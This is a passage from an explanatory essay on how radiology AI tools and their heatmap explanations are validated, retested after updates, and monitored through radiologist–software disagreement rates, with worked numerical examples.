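Explanations would probably have added little at the breast screening site. The update changed the whole image, so the heatmaps might still have marked breast tissue. A simple count of flagged examinations revealed the problem.

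### Two rules for combining the demands

Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) suggest that stronger evidence can sometimes make up for limited explanation. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, they write that a model may need a higher standard of evidence when its transparency and explainability are poor. That evidence could include tests at several centres and prospective evaluation in settings like those where hospitals will use the model.

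The reasoning makes sense for the tools they discuss, some of which combine many measurements of brightness and texture that don't correspond to anything a radiologist can see. A radiologist is unlikely to catch such a tool's errors, so it needs to make few of them.

As a general rule, though, it could let a product face less testing without being any more accurate. For example, two companies might sell the same network for judging whether lung nodules are cancerous. One sells it without an explanation and has to run a prospective trial at several hospitals. The other adds a heatmap, and the regulator classes the product as explainable and accepts a test at one hospital. Both products make the same errors. The heatmap costs far less than the trial, and the regulator would accept the smaller test even if the heatmap misrepresented how the network reached its judgments.

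The second product may even need more evidence than the first, because a convincing heatmap can persuade radiologists to accept wrong outputs. Brady and colleagues write only that opaque tools "may" need more evidence, and they do not propose requiring less for explained ones. But if only opaque tools face an extra requirement, a company can avoid it by adding an explanation, unless someone tests whether the explanation is any good.

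The same statement also advises hospitals to consider how often a tool makes errors, how likely staff are to notice and correct them, and how much harm the remaining ones would do, which is a better basis for the rule. Suppose software makes 200 errors in 10,000 examinations and radiologists correct 60% of them, so 80 reach patients. If an explanation raised the share corrected to 70%, only 60 errors would reach patients, and the maker could reasonably argue for some credit. If it lowered the share to 50%, 100 errors would reach patients. Credit would then depend on a measured effect on errors, which few of the explanations studied so far have shown.

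The American Medical Association's policy, as Robeznieks reports it, calls for both an explanation and data on safety and efficacy. Under this policy, adding a heatmap does not reduce a company's need for a trial.

The policy has a different weakness, which the software in the MASAI trial illustrates. The software marks areas that may be cancer but does not show how it calculated the score, so an independent judge might decide that it is not explainable. It would then need one of the policy's rare exceptions, even though it was tested in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. The maker could instead add a heatmap just to qualify, but radiologists would then be using a display that the trial had not tested.

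The association is right not to accept an explanation in place of clinical validation, because even a good explanation doesn't show how often the system is wrong. The association also requires an explanation, but that requirement is only as useful as the test the explanation has to pass.

### How to validate an explanation

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose such a test. Theirs is the FDA researchers' framework mentioned earlier. It has four criteria, which they apply in this order:

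| Criterion | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar images get similar explanations | Rotate the image, add noise or change the radiation dose, then compare the heatmaps |
| Plausibility | The explanation agrees with expert knowledge | Measure how far the heatmap overlaps the known lesion |
| Fidelity | The explanation matches what the model used | Remove the marked area, scramble the network, or test the method on a simple model whose workings are known |
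| Usefulness | The explanation helps clinicians with the task | Compare their accuracy or speed with and without it |

They measure overlap by *intersection over union*, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels cover 120 in total, so their score is 80/120, or about 0.67.

The first three criteria can be tested with existing images alone, but testing usefulness requires clinicians. Testing the criteria in order means clinicians don't spend time on explanations that have already failed. Lago and colleagues also want each explanation method to come with a card that states its purpose, test results, limitations and known failures.

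The researchers demonstrated the first three criteria on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were artificial, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could change the radiation dose without exposing anyone. They compared two kinds of heatmap for the same lesion detector. Eigen CAM extracts the main patterns in the network's feature maps. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and measures how much each contributes to the prediction.

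In the consistency tests, the heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers altered the dose or rotated the image, even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. One example used a rotation of 50 degrees, far more than a radiographer would normally allow, so smaller rotations would be a fairer test of routine use. In the plausibility tests, Ablation CAM's heatmaps overlapped the lesions significantly more than Eigen CAM's did.

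Ablation CAM also did better on fidelity. The detector became less accurate when the researchers covered the area Ablation CAM had marked most strongly, but not when they covered Eigen CAM's, so it had apparently not depended much on the area Eigen CAM marked. Scrambling the network reduced accuracy whichever method they were testing, so that drop alone could not distinguish the two. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can lower accuracy for other reasons too.

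The example did not include a test of usefulness, so it cannot show whether either heatmap would help a radiologist. The framework also sets no pass marks, so developers have to choose and justify their own for each task. This leaves them room to choose marks that their product meets.

The order of the criteria is also questionable. A heatmap that correctly reveals a detector's reliance on chest drains would fail the plausibility check, and a developer who stopped there would never learn that the heatmap was faithful. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, in which a classifier uses patient information in the image background, and conclude that developers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently. That advice is hard to reconcile with making one a precondition for testing the other. Testing fidelity first would avoid the problem, because a faithful but implausible explanation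 would be a reason to investigate the model.

### What to retest after a change

Results for an explanation belong to a particular combination of model, explanation method and type of image. Changing one part can leave some of the earlier evidence intact:

| Change | Software's accuracy | Consistency, plausibility and fidelity | Clinicians' performance with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Retest | Retest | Retest if outputs or explanations differ noticeably |
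| The developer changes only the heatmap method | Stays the same | Retest | Retest |
| The hospital installs a new scanner | Retest | Retest on the new images | Retest if either of the other results has changed |
| The hospital changes the alert threshold | Recalculate | Stay the same for a given image | Check how clinicians handle the new number of alerts |

Retraining a model can change its heatmaps, as Arun and colleagues found. A company could confirm that an update is as accurate as the previous version and still give radiologists explanations that nobody has tested. Changing only the heatmap method doesn't affect the software's own accuracy, but it may lead radiologists to accept more of the software's errors.

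A full trial after every update would be impractical. The college's 2024 guidance suggests keeping collections of images with well-established diagnoses, such as biopsy-confirmed cancers, and running each new version of the software on them. If experts also outlined the lesions, the same images could be used to retest the explanations. The collections need regular additions, or they will gradually stop representing the hospital's patients.

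Brady and colleagues recommend that hospitals repeat their local tests whenever the AI software or the equipment changes in a relevant way. They also recommend re-evaluating every model at least once a year, because performance tends to decline as patients, scanners and scanning methods change.

### Learning from disagreements

Between these tests, hospitals can track how often radiologists and the software disagree. The college's 2026 guidance gives an example in which the disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The hospital then reviews the affected cases and monitors all pneumothorax results more closely until it finds the cause.

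The guidance also sets out a way to audit a pneumothorax detector, first in shadow mode and then in live use. Staff compare the software's results with radiologists' reports and re-examine the cases where they differ, ideally with an expert deciding which was right. This is practical because staff re-examine only a small number of cases, but it cannot find errors that the radiologist and the software both make.

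Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax. The software and the radiologist both detect the same 80, each detects another 5 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 10. Reviewing their disagreements brings the number of known cases to 90. The software detected 85 of these, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% but is really 85%. To find the other 10, the hospital would need later CT scans or patients' outcomes. Under the guidance, pathology results or final outcomes are the preferred reference where possible.

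Another problem in live use is that radiologists have usually seen the software's answer before they finish their reports, which can affect how often they disagree with it. Suppose the software is wrong on 500 of 10,000 X-rays and radiologists overrule 300 of those errors. If they never overrule a correct output, the disagreement rate is 3%. If they come to rely on the software more and overrule only 150 errors, the rate falls to 1.5%. This looks like an improvement in the monitoring figures, even though the software is no better and 350 of its errors now go uncorrected instead of 200.

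A more informative log would record the radiologist's judgment before the software's result appears, then the result, any explanation shown, the final report and eventually the patient's outcome. A hospital could use it to calculate how often radiologists abandoned a correct judgment and how often explanations look plausible for right and wrong outputs. If the system showed explanations for a random half of examinations, the hospital could also test whether they help in daily work, which single-session experiments cannot do. Recording all this takes time, so a hospital might do it only for a sample, which should include cases where everyone agreed.

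Pooling such logs could uncover failures too rare for any trial to detect. If software fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases, hospitals that together process 100,000 X-rays a year would have about 100 failures to learn from, provided they recognised them. Brady and colleagues favour registries that combine results from many sites, and describe how a registry might trace a brain haemorrhage detector's poor results to a single CT scanner after a software upgrade. Explanations could then help engineers decide what to test first, for example if heatmaps for the disputed scans kept marking the same streak.

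Radiologists' disagreements with software are much less useful when the software predicts future disease. A radiologist who doubts a woman's five-year cancer risk score has no better estimate to record, and even with a complete log, it would take years to get the outcomes that could show whether the scores were accurate.
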